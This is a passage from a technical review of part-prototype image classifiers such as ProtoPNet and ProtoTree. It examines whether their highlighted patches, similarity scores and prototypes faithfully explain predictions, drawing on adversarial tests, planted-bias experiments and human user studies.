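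| Model | Training | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy, before and after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Original | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4%, 68.2% |
| | Changed | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 76.5%, 74.0% |
| TesNet | Original | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6%, 75.8% |
| | Changed | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 82.6%, 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | Original | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8%, 76.0% |
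| | Changed | 30.0% | 8.4% | 4.1 | 81.2%, 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | Original | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5%, 70.4% |
| | Changed | 20.7% | 1.7% | 6.2 | 82.9%, 78.0% |

ProtoPNet's location change of 24% is equivalent to moving a box 80 pixels wide sideways by about 11 pixels, although the average could also include a few large jumps. The activation change looks more serious. A drop of 23.7% would lower the activation for the woodpecker's head from 6.499 to 4.96, which under ProtoPNet's formula means its distance from the prototype more than doubles. Both changes come from pixels that the explanation leaves out.

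Activation change is a poor way to compare models, because they use different similarity formulas. ProtoPNet's score falls steeply when a very close match gets slightly worse, while ProtoTree's hardly changes. ProtoTree's activation change is therefore much smaller than ProtoPNet's, even though its accuracy fell by 12.1 points, the most of the four models. TesNet's low figures may have a similar cause. When Sacha and colleagues removed TesNet's special training penalties, the results were about the same, so they suspect its robustness comes from its similarity function, which doesn't use distance.

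Most of the improvement came from masking. With masking alone, ProtoPNet's activation change fell from 23.7% to 5.0%, and its accuracy on unaltered photographs rose to 78.6%. The best TesNet used no alignment loss. Masking adds almost nothing to training time, whereas the alignment loss increases it by about 40%. ProtoPool barely improved with either method.

The size of the receptive field seems to matter too. With a VGG16 backbone instead of ResNet34, the original ProtoPNet's activation change was only 7.0%. Sacha and colleagues attribute this to VGG's narrower receptive field, though the two backbones also differ in other ways. The problem also occurs with the car photographs, where ProtoPNet's activation change was 28.4%. The changes to training reduced it to 1.3%.

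These figures describe a worst case, because the attack searches for the most damaging changes, and ordinary photographs don't contain such patterns. The benchmark shows that pixels outside the box *can* alter a match, but it doesn't measure how much they contributed to the match in the original photograph.

### Tracing a score back to the pixels

A more direct approach is to keep the network as it is and replace the enlarged activation map with a better one. Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, introduced prototypical relevance propagation, which starts from a prototype's similarity score at its best-matching position and works backwards through the network. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

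relevance passed to an input = (input's contribution / total contribution) × unit's relevance.

If a unit has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs receive 6 and 2, in proportion to their contributions. At the prototype layer, the largest shares go to the numbers in the latent vector that are closest to the prototype's. The process ends with a relevance for each pixel. Unlike simple enlargement, the process uses the backbone's weights. But several rules for dividing relevance are reasonable, so the map depends partly on which ones the researcher chooses.

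Gautam and colleagues tested ProtoPNet's usual heat maps on traffic signs. They added a yellow square, like a sticky note, to every stop sign in the training data. The trained network recognised 100% of the stop signs with the square and only 6.5% of those without it, so it was relying on the square. According to the heat maps, at most two of the ten stop-sign prototypes involved the square. After Gautam and colleagues removed those two and refitted the scoring layer, the network still recognised 88.8% of the stop signs with the square, compared with 38.2% of those without it. The remaining eight prototypes must therefore have carried information about the square that the heat maps didn't show.

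In a second network, trained with the square on half of the stop signs, relevance propagation highlighted the square for all ten prototypes, though more weakly for three of them. It also ranked the pixels' relevance better than the heat maps did. Gautam and colleagues started from a random image and copied in the pixels of a real stop sign, most relevant first. The similarity scores rose faster with relevance propagation's ranking than with the heat maps' ranking.

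Xu-Darme and colleagues found the opposite error, in which the usual picture suggests a bias that the model may not have. They compared three ways of drawing a patch: enlarging the activation map, relevance propagation, and SmoothGrads, which measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel and averages the result over several noisy copies of the image. For each method, they blacked out the highest-ranked pixels, up to 2% of the image, and recorded how much of the similarity score remained. Their shorter paper, *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), adds a random ranking for comparison. The table gives the average share of the score that remained on test photographs, for networks with a ResNet50 backbone. A lower share means the method was better at finding the pixels that the score depended on.

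| Drawing method | ProtoPNet, cropped birds | ProtoPNet, cars | ProtoTree, birds | ProtoTree, cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged map | 71% | 88% | 95% | 91% |
| SmoothGrads | 66% | 71% | 82% | 84% |
| Relevance propagation | 61% | 68% | 65% | 71% |
| Random | 93% | 94% | 98% | 97% |

For ProtoTree, the enlarged map is only slightly better than picking pixels at random. For ProtoPNet on cropped birds, it is much better than random and not far behind the alternatives. Cropping probably helps because the bird fills most of the picture, so even a misplaced box is likely to land on it.

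The choice of highlighting method can greatly change which parts of an image a ProtoTree seems to use. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a patch as background if less than 5% of it overlapped the bird. With the enlarged map, 51.9% of the patches in test photographs were background, compared with only 0.5% with relevance propagation. A user who saw the enlarged maps might reject the model for using branches to classify birds. The relevance propagation result doesn't fully rule this out, because a patch that is 90% branch and 10% bird would not count as background.

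Relevance propagation takes little compute, running about 1.4 times as long as SmoothGrads with ten noisy copies. It also gives a rough idea of how much of the image matters in practice. For ProtoPNet's prototypes with ResNet50, blacking out less than 2% of the training image removed over 80% of the similarity score on average. With VGG19 it took about 7%, even though VGG19's theoretical receptive field is smaller. So a network whose receptive field covers the whole image can still depend heavily on a small region.

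### Shapley values

Wolf and colleagues proposed ProtoPFaith to get a pixel map with mathematical guarantees. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a result fairly among the players who produced it. Here the players are pixels, and a pixel's Shapley value is the average change in the result when that pixel is revealed, over every possible order of revealing the pixels.

Suppose a match scores 0 when both the head and the branch are hidden, 2 when only the head is visible, 0 when only the branch is visible, and 6 when both are visible. The head adds 2 if we reveal it first and 6 if we reveal it second, so its Shapley value is the average, 4. The branch adds 0 or 4, so its value is 2. The values add up to the full score of 6, and the branch gets credit for strengthening the match even though it adds nothing by itself.

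Wolf and colleagues judge explanations by a list of axioms, all of which Shapley values satisfy. One, completeness, requires the values to add up to the change in the model's output. Another, the dummy axiom, requires a value of zero for any pixel that has no effect. ProtoPNet's enlarged maps violate both. The scoring layer satisfies both because it is linear, which supports Chen and colleagues' argument about the numbers. Wolf and colleagues object to the logarithm in the similarity formula, and remove it, because it means the class total is no longer a weighted sum of distances. But the total is still exactly a weighted sum of similarity scores, so this seems a much smaller problem than the one with the maps.

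The method has to approximate the Shapley values, because 50,176 pixels have far too many possible orders to try. Even the approximation took about 90 minutes per image on an NVIDIA A100, a powerful data-centre chip. That may be fast enough for auditing a few prototypes, but not for explaining every prediction to a user.

Wolf and colleagues tested the maps on the training images that the prototypes came from. They removed the highest-ranked pixels one by one and measured how far the image moved from the prototype. On their summary score, ProtoPFaith did over 1,000 times better than the enlarged maps for all eight networks. The ratio is that large because the enlarged maps scored almost zero, so it doesn't mean that ProtoPFaith is 1,000 times more faithful.

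 The comparison also has no random ranking, and in Xu-Darme and colleagues' test, ProtoPNet's enlarged maps were clearly better than random.

More importantly, the prototypes drew on most of the image. This fits Xu-Darme and colleagues' result, since blacking out a small region can ruin a match even if many other pixels also contribute a little. On chest X-rays, ProtoPNet's usual maps placed almost all of the pneumonia prototypes in the background, while ProtoPFaith's maps highlighted parts of the lungs. But Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the new maps are harder to interpret, and there is no small patch to crop out and show beside a prototype.

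### Is the picture or the model at fault?

Both the drawing method and the model can make the highlighted region misleading. Xu-Darme and colleagues kept the network fixed and changed the drawing method, and nearly all of ProtoTree's apparent background patches disappeared, so the drawing method had caused those errors. Sacha and colleagues kept the drawing method and changed how ProtoPNet was trained, which made the model much less sensitive to pixels outside the highlighted box. Better drawing could not have fixed that problem, because when a score depends on pixels all over the photograph, no small box can show everything the model used.

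Relevance propagation and ProtoPFaith produce better maps, but they are post hoc methods, and part of the original case for ProtoPNet was that it didn't need any. Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that prototype models with convolutional backbones are "currently not inherently self-explainable". This is fair if it refers to the whole explanation, from pixels to prediction, but the explanation still shows exactly how the prototype similarity scores are combined into the prediction.

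Carmichael and colleagues instead change the model so that the highlighted region has to be correct. The backbone of their network, PixPNet, has a limited receptive field, so each latent vector can depend on only part of the image, and the program highlights exactly that part. They report that PixPNet's accuracy is competitive with that of other part-prototype models.

A highlighted region can correctly show which pixels the model used and still not be on the part the reader expects. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examines models that predict named features of a bird, such as its wing colour, before they predict its species. In the most constrained version, each position depends on a square of only 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the photograph, so the source of the evidence is known. Even so, how close the strongest response was to the right body part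 depended heavily on the training labels, and it was much closer with labels for each individual photograph.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The 2026 version of the survey by Elhadri and colleagues still lists misplaced matches among the open challenges for part-prototype models. It also notes that rectangular patches often contain several things, so the reader has to guess which one mattered.

Some recent tests of faithfulness don't check whether the highlighted region shows what the model used. The deletion test that Alehdaghi and colleagues used for PCMNet, for example, would give the same result even if the program drew every box in the wrong place.

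*Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) calls an explanation aligned if it directly underlies the prediction. Alignment is only one of the paper's four criteria, and another is whether the explanation picks up relevant signals in the data. A model can do well on one criterion and badly on another, so proving that an explanation is aligned doesn't prove that it meets the other three.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) contains the most demanding recent test. Its vision transformer keeps the parts of an image separate, and each part contributes a term to the class score. The terms add up exactly to the score, but the paper points out that this would be true of any model with a linear final layer. It therefore also tests whether a part's stated contribution predicts the effect of removing that part from the image.

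It then replaces one part with the same part from a photograph of another class. If the explanation is accurate, the new part should support the other class, and the terms for the remaining parts should stay the same. On data sets of closely related classes, the new part supported the other class in 57% to 80% of cases and the original class in at most 0.5%. No other part's term changed by more than 0.044. In an ordinary ProtoPNet, where most latent vectors can depend on the whole photograph, replacing a bird's head could also change the score for its wing.

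## Does the model's idea of similarity match a person's?

To follow a prototype explanation, a reader has to see why the network scored two patches as similar. The reader may not see this even when the highlighted region is accurate, because the network measures similarity by distance in the latent space, while the reader judges it by eye.

*This Looks Like That... Does it?*, by Adrian Hoffmann and three colleagues, says these explanations assume that ProtoPNet rates two patches as similar if and only if a person would. A person should therefore be able to see the resemblance when the similarity score is high, and two patches that a person can barely tell apart should get nearly the same score. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that pointing to a resemblance explains a decision only to someone who finds the two things alike for the same reasons. Anyone else would have to interpret the latent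 vectors, which come from an opaque backbone.

The equivalence isn't enough for this argument, because two people may agree that two birds' feet look alike for different reasons, one because both are red and the other because both are webbed, and then disagree about the next pair. Taken literally, the equivalence is also too strict, since people disagree with one another about what looks alike. A few counterexamples don't make the explanations useless. How often the network and people disagree, and whether a reader would notice, matters more.

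### Moving a head to the stomach

Hoffmann and colleagues first looked for patches that ProtoPNet scores as similar although people see no resemblance. They started with a bird photograph that the network classified correctly and a prototype that it found in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. They then adjusted the pixels to maximise

average score at the new place − average score at the old place.

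Researchers altered photographs in 40 small steps, never changing a colour value by more than 8 on its scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for people to notice. In one example, the network then matched its prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity score than it had given the head. It still classified the photograph correctly, so the prediction would not alert a user to the mismatch.

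This attack changes the patches being compared, whereas Sacha and colleagues' attack changes only pixels outside the highlighted box, to test whether the box leaves anything out. A network could therefore pass their test and still fail this one.

Hoffmann and colleagues measured how often the attack works on 200 correctly classified photographs. For each photograph, they tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes and counted a success if at least one moved. They also tested networks after adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause mistakes.

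| Backbone | Training | Attack succeeded | Accuracy on unaltered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Ordinary | 99.5% | 75.8% |
| | Adversarial | 34.0% | 56.3% |
| ResNet34 | Ordinary | 93.0% | 79.6% |
| | Adversarial | 27.0% | 58.8% |

With ordinary training, the attack worked on 93% of the photographs. This measure favors the attacker, because only one of five tries has to succeed. If the tries were independent, a success rate of 41% per prototype would produce the same result. Adversarial training reduced the success rate by about two-thirds, but it also lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

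Newer forms of adversarial training may avoid this drawback. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2025) tested them on two networks that identify birds by sound, including a prototype model called AudioProtoPNet. The more effective form improved average performance on unaltered recordings by up to 10.5% in relative terms. It also raised AudioProtoPNet's score for how well its prototypes withstood attacks, from 0.27 to 0.65. But the training recordings targeted particular birds, while the test recordings captured whole soundscapes, and adversarial training may have helped by preparing the networks for that difference. The gain might not carry over to CUB, whose training and test photographs come from the same collection.

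Neural networks without prototypes are also vulnerable to this kind of attack, so the prototypes probably didn't cause ProtoPNet's weakness. They didn't protect against it either. When Hoffmann and colleagues used changes of the same maximum size to attack the prediction instead of the prototypes, the accuracy of both ordinarily trained ProtoPNets fell to zero.

### Compression that people don't notice

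In the second test, Hoffmann and colleagues used JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller by discarding detail and leaves faint artefacts that people hardly see. They heavily compressed all the photographs of 100 randomly chosen bird species, left those of the other 100 species unchanged, and trained ProtoPNets on the mixture. Something similar could happen by accident, without an attacker, when a data set combines pictures from two sources.

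On compressed test photographs, the networks matched prototypes to sensible parts of the image and gave those matches high scores. When Hoffmann and colleagues used the original versions instead, the scores dropped sharply, and different prototypes often scored highest. Accuracy on the whole test set fell from 80–82% to 45–50%.

The drop is even larger for the species that had compressed photographs. Half of the species never had any, so about half of the test set was the same in both tests. If accuracy on that half stayed at its earlier level, it must have fallen to between 9% and 18% on the other half. The networks apparently learned to use the artefacts to narrow the choice from 200 species to 100. That would also explain why they were 2.6 to 4.7 points more accurate with the artefacts than networks trained and tested on the original photographs.

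None of this was visible in the explanations. When Gautam and colleagues added a yellow square to stop signs, a better heat map could reveal that the network relied on the square. In this case, even a perfect heat map would highlight a patch of the bird where the reader would see only feathers.

Compressing a random half of the training images from all species removed most of the effect. Accuracy was then 76–78% on the original photographs and 75–77% on compressed ones. Networks that had never trained on compressed images reached 76–80%, so most of the lost accuracy was an advantage that came from the artefacts, although Hoffmann and colleagues describe the loss as trading accuracy for robustness. The scores still changed somewhat when the artefacts disappeared, and this remedy works only if someone already suspects the problem.

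Hoffmann and colleagues present their paper as a "call for caution" and don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They are most concerned about medical images, where people are worse at spotting an odd match than in pictures of birds.

### What does a prototype respond to?

A reader may agree that two patches look alike without knowing which characteristic produced the similarity score. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) test this by changing one characteristic of a photograph at a time. They shift its hue, fade its colours, reduce its contrast, warp its shapes or smooth away its fine texture. They measure the characteristic's importance by how much the similarity score falls at the same position in the image.

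To describe a prototype in general, they average these falls over all the training photographs, giving more weight to photographs that match the prototype well:

importance = Σ (original score × fall in score) / Σ (original score).

Suppose a hue shift lowers one photograph's similarity score from 5.0 to 2.0 and another's from 1.0 to 0.9. The average fall is 1.55, or about 2.5 if each fall is weighted by the photograph's original score. The weighting makes sense because the second photograph probably doesn't contain the prototype's part, so its small fall is weak evidence of whether hue matters.

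A person who sees only a prototype's picture may misjudge which features matter to the model. One ProtoPNet prototype shows red, webbed feet, and someone might assume that it represents webbing. By the method's measurements, hue mattered most, and the best matches from other species had red feet that weren't webbed. Another prototype shows a red eye, but hue mattered little, and its best matches had dark and light stripes around the eye. Several prototypes for the white pelican look much the same to a person, but one depends mostly on shape and contrast, another on hue and a third on texture.

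In these cases, the network and a person might agree about which patches match, but the person would guess the wrong reason and make bad predictions about other birds. The method is a practical remedy because it works on a finished network, whereas LucidPPN has to be designed to separate colour from shape and texture.

The evidence for the method itself is weaker, since nobody knows the true importance of each characteristic. Nauta and colleagues mainly checked the results by looking at matching photographs, which is convincing for the examples shown but covers few of the 2,000 prototypes. They also report that the importance scores don't differ significantly between training and test photographs, but the p-values they give are tiny, which would normally indicate that they do.

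The changes can also overlap, because smoothing a texture may blur an outline. The scores are better suited to comparing prototypes than to deciding whether the network relies more on colour or texture overall, because Nauta and colleagues set the strength of each change so that all five move the latent vectors equally far on average. A full description of the network would have 10,000 importance scores, five for each prototype.

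### Does a prototype keep finding the same part?

If a prototype represents a bird's head, it should match heads in other photographs. Chen and colleagues supported this with examples. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, measured it using CUB's labels for the positions of 15 body parts. They wanted scores that anyone could reproduce without human raters, which the HIVE evaluation requires.

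For each test photograph of a prototype's species, they draw a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the strongest match and record which body parts fall inside it. From these records they calculate two scores:

- The consistency score is the percentage of prototypes for which some body part appears in the box in at least 80% of the photographs.
- The stability score is the average percentage of photographs in which the parts in the box stay exactly the same after the researchers add random noise.

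Given 30 test photographs, a prototype is consistent if its box contains the same part, such as the throat, in at least 24 of them.

The table shows the range of results across five backbones.

| Model | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0–21.5 | 19.8–28.9 | 68.7–73.2% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1–31.6 | 53.8–60.4 | 78.0–80.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4–48.5 | 55.3–62.7 | 78.4–82.0% |
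| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9–61.4 | 53.5–64.7 | 77.9–83.3% |
| TesNet | 46.8–63.1 | 58.2–67.5 | 81.4–84.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 56.5–72.0 | 63.5–72.1 | 82.5–86.5% |

With every backbone, more than two-thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes failed the consistency test. Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the prototypes are not interpretable, and that a few well-chosen pictures are poor evidence of interpretability. The second conclusion seems right, but the first is less certain because a sensible prototype can fail the test. For example, CUB labels the left and right wings separately, so a prototype that finds whichever wing faces the camera could count as inconsistent. The boxes also come from enlarged activation maps, which can be in the wrong place.

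A misleading prototype can also pass the test. Several of the 15 parts are on the head, so a large box near the head could easily contain the same part in many images. More importantly, the score measures only where the prototype matches. A prototype that always matches the head might be responding to its colour, shape or compression artefacts.

Prototypes can become much more consistent without training on body-part labels. With a ResNet34 backbone, Huang and colleagues raised ProtoPNet's consistency from 15.1 to 70.6. Of this gain, 37.8 points came from fairly simple changes, including a different similarity formula and a penalty that makes a species' prototypes more varied. Another 14.6 points came from letting each prototype count only towards its own species. Huang and colleagues argue that prototypes in ProtoPNet otherwise have conflicting requirements, such as matching a chipping sparrow's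 wing but not the almost identical wing of a field sparrow. The last 3.1 points came from aligning the final grid's layout with that of an earlier layer, which preserves positions better.

*Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports that prototypes taken from networks with ordinary training and no special design scored better than those of earlier models. Consistency was 3.8 to 9.4 points higher on four backbones, and stability was 11 to 23.7 points higher on four. It seems that prototypes can keep matching the same part without being built into the network.

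Another approach is to measure whether the matched images look alike. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) does this with LPIPS and DISTS, two automatic measures designed to agree with human judgements of visual similarity. Across five data sets, its prototypes scored on average 17% better than those of the best competing model. The paper acknowledges that the measures are imperfect substitutes for human judges. Both measures use neural networks to compare images, so they may miss some of the same things prototype models miss.

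### A 0 that counts towards the other digits

A picture can also give the wrong idea of a prototype's role in the calculation. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu, 2025) extends Li and colleagues' digit network, which uses a decoder to turn each prototype into a picture of a whole digit. In one experiment, the extended network only had to distinguish 0s from other digits. Its four prototypes were copied from a deeper network and held fixed while the rest of the network trained. It reached 99.83% accuracy.

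One of the four prototypes decodes to a clear 0, and the twelve test images closest to it are all 0s. But when García-Cuesta and colleagues converted its weights into a share for each class, 66% went to "others". The network still classified the twelve images correctly, because its prediction depends on the distances to all four prototypes.

A share of 66% is only a mild preference, and anyone who checked the weights would see the mismatch. ProtoPNet largely avoids this problem by assigning each prototype to a species and starting it with a positive weight for that species. But Huang and colleagues found that fitting the scoring layer can turn some of these weights negative, so that a match with a species' own prototype lowers that species' total score.

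In another experiment, with all ten digits, García-Cuesta and colleagues used random vectors as prototypes and kept them fixed throughout training. Accuracy was about the same as with prototypes copied from a trained network, probably because the encoder can learn to place the digits around any set of fixed points. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network found good prototypes. The random prototypes weren't meaningless, though, since they also decoded to sharp pictures by the end of training.

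### Classifying birds with car prototypes

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) show the same thing more dramatically by changing the prototypes after training. They trained ProtoViT on CUB, replaced its prototypes with the closest patches from photographs of cars, and refitted the scoring layer. They also tried patches from bird species that aren't in CUB. The table shows the average accuracy on CUB over five runs.

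| Backbone | Original prototypes | Other bird species | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

With car prototypes, the two larger models lost 2.5 and 1.5 points of accuracy, while the smallest lost 6.7. For CaiT-XXS-24, using cars or birds for the new prototypes made almost no difference. Accuracy fell further, by 9 to 16 points, when Baniecki and Biecek skipped the careful search for close patches and simply projected the prototypes onto car photographs during training.

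Some of the resulting matches are absurd, such as a least auklet's eye matched with a car's headlight, which scores 3.23 out of a possible 4. Here the model's measure of similarity differs from a person's even though no noise was added to the bird photograph. Other matches are easier to believe, such as a black wing matched with a black car door. Baniecki and Biecek warn that people tend to look for a resemblance once they expect one, so a user who sees only small patches might not notice that anything is wrong.

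They conclude that prototype networks have an inherent flaw and are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong. In the two-dimensional example, prototypes at (2, 1) and (6, 5) put the class boundary at x + y = 7. Prototypes at (−8, −9) and (16, 15) produce the same boundary and therefore the same predictions, even if every real case is close to one of the original two. We can't tell from accuracy which pair is typical of its class, but the existence of the second pair doesn't make the first any less typical.

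The car prototypes show that a model's accuracy is no evidence that its prototypes are meaningful, but they don't show that the original bird prototypes were meaningless. Finding that out requires testing the bird prototypes themselves, as Nauta and colleagues and Huang and colleagues did.

The result also limits what we can conclude from Huang and colleagues' finding that more accurate models tend to have more consistent prototypes. That pattern may well hold among models with ordinary training, but even there the relationship is weak. With ResNet34, ProtoPool was more than twice as consistent as ProtoPNet but only 1.1 points more accurate, and an ordinary ResNet34 without prototypes was more accurate than both.

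Baniecki and Biecek also found that a model can be manipulated so that its explanations don't show the real cause of a prediction. For applications where security matters, they suggest concept bottleneck models, whose intermediate features have names and labels that people can check. They did not test whether those models are harder to manipulate.

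## Do prototype explanations help people?

An explanation can help people in three ways. They may like it, and so trust the model more or prefer to use it. They may learn to predict the model's answers. Or they may make better decisions, for instance by rejecting the model's mistakes. Success in one of these ways doesn't guarantee success in another. For example, a birdwatcher who accepts every answer from a model that is right 80% of the time will also be right 80% of the time, whether or not an explanation has taught them to predict those answers.

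People who see a prototype explanation usually see the prediction too, and a prediction from an accurate model can improve decisions by itself. To find the effect of the explanation, researchers have to compare people who see both with people who see only the prediction, but many studies leave out the prediction-only group.

### Sorting recipes and foxes

The earliest tests measured whether prototypes give people a clear idea of a group of cases. Kim, Rudin and Shah tested the Bayesian Case Model on recipes described only by their ingredients. Each of 24 participants assigned 16 recipes to clusters, choosing from four to six clusters for each recipe. For eight recipes, they saw the ingredients of each cluster's prototype. For the other eight, they saw an equally long list of the ingredients that a standard topic model ranked highest. Half of the participants started with the prototypes and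 half with the topic model's lists.

They answered 85.9% of 192 questions correctly with prototypes and 71.3% of 192 with the topic model, taking about 32 seconds per question either way. But they didn't rate the prototypes any higher, so they apparently hadn't noticed how much better they did with them.

One plausible reason for the difference is that the ingredients in a real recipe are cooked together, whereas a topic's top ingredients may never appear in the same dish. The test did not evaluate the other half of the model's output, the list of important features, because Kim, Rudin and Shah left it out of the display.

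Kim, Khanna and Koyejo ran their pilot study of MMD-critic with only four people. In each question, participants saw six groups of similar animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and assigned a new photograph to one of the groups. Every condition except the last used the same number of images.

| What participants saw | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
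| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random images | 55% | 1.31 |
| All images | 56% | 1.86 |

Prototypes seem to have been more useful than random images, and even than all the images together. The evidence that adding criticisms helps is much weaker. Each condition had only about 18 answers, so the 12.5-point gain from criticisms amounts to about two answers. A NIPS 2016 reviewer of the paper also pointed out that randomly chosen criticisms might have helped just as much.

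In both studies, people had to understand groups of cases. Neither study asked them to judge a prediction that might be wrong.

### Accepting wrong predictions

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge such predictions. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with two methods that produce heat maps. Grad-CAM is a post hoc method that highlights the regions most important to a trained network's prediction. BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small regions of the image, so its heat map is built in.

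In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the class they thought was correct. The researchers hid the names of the bird species so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. The table shows the results on CUB. The last column covers only photographs the model classified correctly, and guessing would give 25%.

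| Method | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Right class chosen out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |

With every method, people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. ProtoPNet had the largest gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong predictions, at 19.6 points, so its explanations helped people spot errors a little. If half of the predictions had been wrong, the participants who saw ProtoPNet's explanations would have judged only about 60% of all predictions correctly.

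Kim, Meister and colleagues attribute the high acceptance rates to confirmation bias, meaning that people tend to believe a prediction when they see an explanation for it. They may be right, but the study can't establish this because every participant saw an explanation. People might accept most of a computer's suggestions even without one. The researchers compared the results with guessing rather than with a group that saw no explanations, because the class names were hidden and such a group would have had no basis for judging the predictions.

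ProtoTree's 33.8% is hard to compare with the other scores because the task was different. The full tree overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so participants saw the model's path up to the last two forks and decided whether each remaining prototype was present. These two decisions led to one of four classes. If the decisions were independent and equally difficult, a score of 33.8% means that people agreed with the model on each one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The difficulty was in seeing whether a prototype matched rather than in following the tree, since participants scored 86.5% on questions about a simple decision tree.

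Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, these ratings had almost no correlation with the model's similarity scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other. Neither was statistically significant, and the p-values are consistent with only about ten data points, so ProtoPNet's figures are weak evidence either way.

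Participants rated their understanding of the method at 3.7 out of 5 before the task, 3.8 after it, and 3.5 once they had seen their scores. They still liked having explanations, although the explanations had done little to help them find errors. The researchers then asked how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for participants to prefer it. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

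The study has other limits. The participants were lay people who knew little about machine learning, and a bird expert might notice differences that they missed. ProtoPNet's display left out the similarity scores and weights, so participants judged a simplified explanation. Kim, Meister and colleagues never gave people the four-way task on photographs that ProtoPNet or ProtoTree had misclassified. With Grad-CAM, people scored 71.2% on correctly classified photographs but only 26.4% on misclassified ones, about the same as guessing. When asked which class the model had predicted, people scored 53.6% on misclassified photographs, so the heat maps were a better guide to the model's choice than to the right answer. The 54.5% that people scored with ProtoPNet might fall similarly on photographs it had misclassified.

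### Guessing the model's answer

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object to several features of HIVE. Participants have to give fine-grained ratings, which people interpret differently. The rectangles can cover much more than the region that matched. HIVE also hides the similarity scores and sorts the prototypes by class, whereas ProtoPNet combines the scores of all its prototypes. The hidden scores seem the most serious problem, because people can't follow the calculation without them. But Kim, Meister and colleagues simplified the display after pilot tests, and few users would study the full version.

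Davoodi and colleagues ran three tests on Mechanical Turk, using images of birds, cars, and seven groups of cats, dogs and related animals. The researchers outlined the matching region instead of drawing a rectangle around it. In the first test, annotators judged whether each prototype marked a relevant part of the animal or car. In the second, they judged whether a prototype and its match in a new image looked alike. In both tests, they compared two examples at a time and could accept both or neither. In the third, they guessed which class the model had predicted. The models included SPARROW, a variant of ProtoPNet designed to make prototypes more distinct and coherent.

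| Model | Prototype marks a relevant part | Match looks similar | Model's class guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | Not tested |

The middle column supports the critics of latent similarity. Even for the best model, people saw a resemblance in fewer than half of the matches with the prototypes that mattered most to the prediction. A prototype can be clear by itself and still match badly. Almost all of TesNet's prototypes marked a sensible part, but people saw no resemblance in 57% of its matches.

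The task behind ProtoPNet's 96.0% in the last column was easier than it sounds. The display listed the ten prototypes with the highest similarity scores, each with its class number and a percentage for its relative score. The instructions said that the model decides by how similar and how frequent the prototypes are. If seven of the ten belong to class 14, people can guess class 14 without looking at the pictures. The result shows that people can follow the last step of the calculation, which is also the step that the explanation reports most faithfully, but they may still not know why the patches matched.

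Davoodi and colleagues also used only images for which the top ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision. Most images met this condition for ProtoPNet and *Deformable ProtoPNet*. ProtoPool reproduced only 12% of its decisions on CUB with its top ten prototypes, and 39% with its top 100. It therefore scored low in the guessing test even though it was tested on the images that should have been easiest to explain. This is probably because each ProtoPool prototype belongs to several classes, so the display listed three class numbers for every prototype and counting no longer worked.

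The results of HIVE and the guessing test are therefore consistent. People can often work out what ProtoPNet predicted but are poor at telling whether the prediction is right.

### Comparing people with and without explanations

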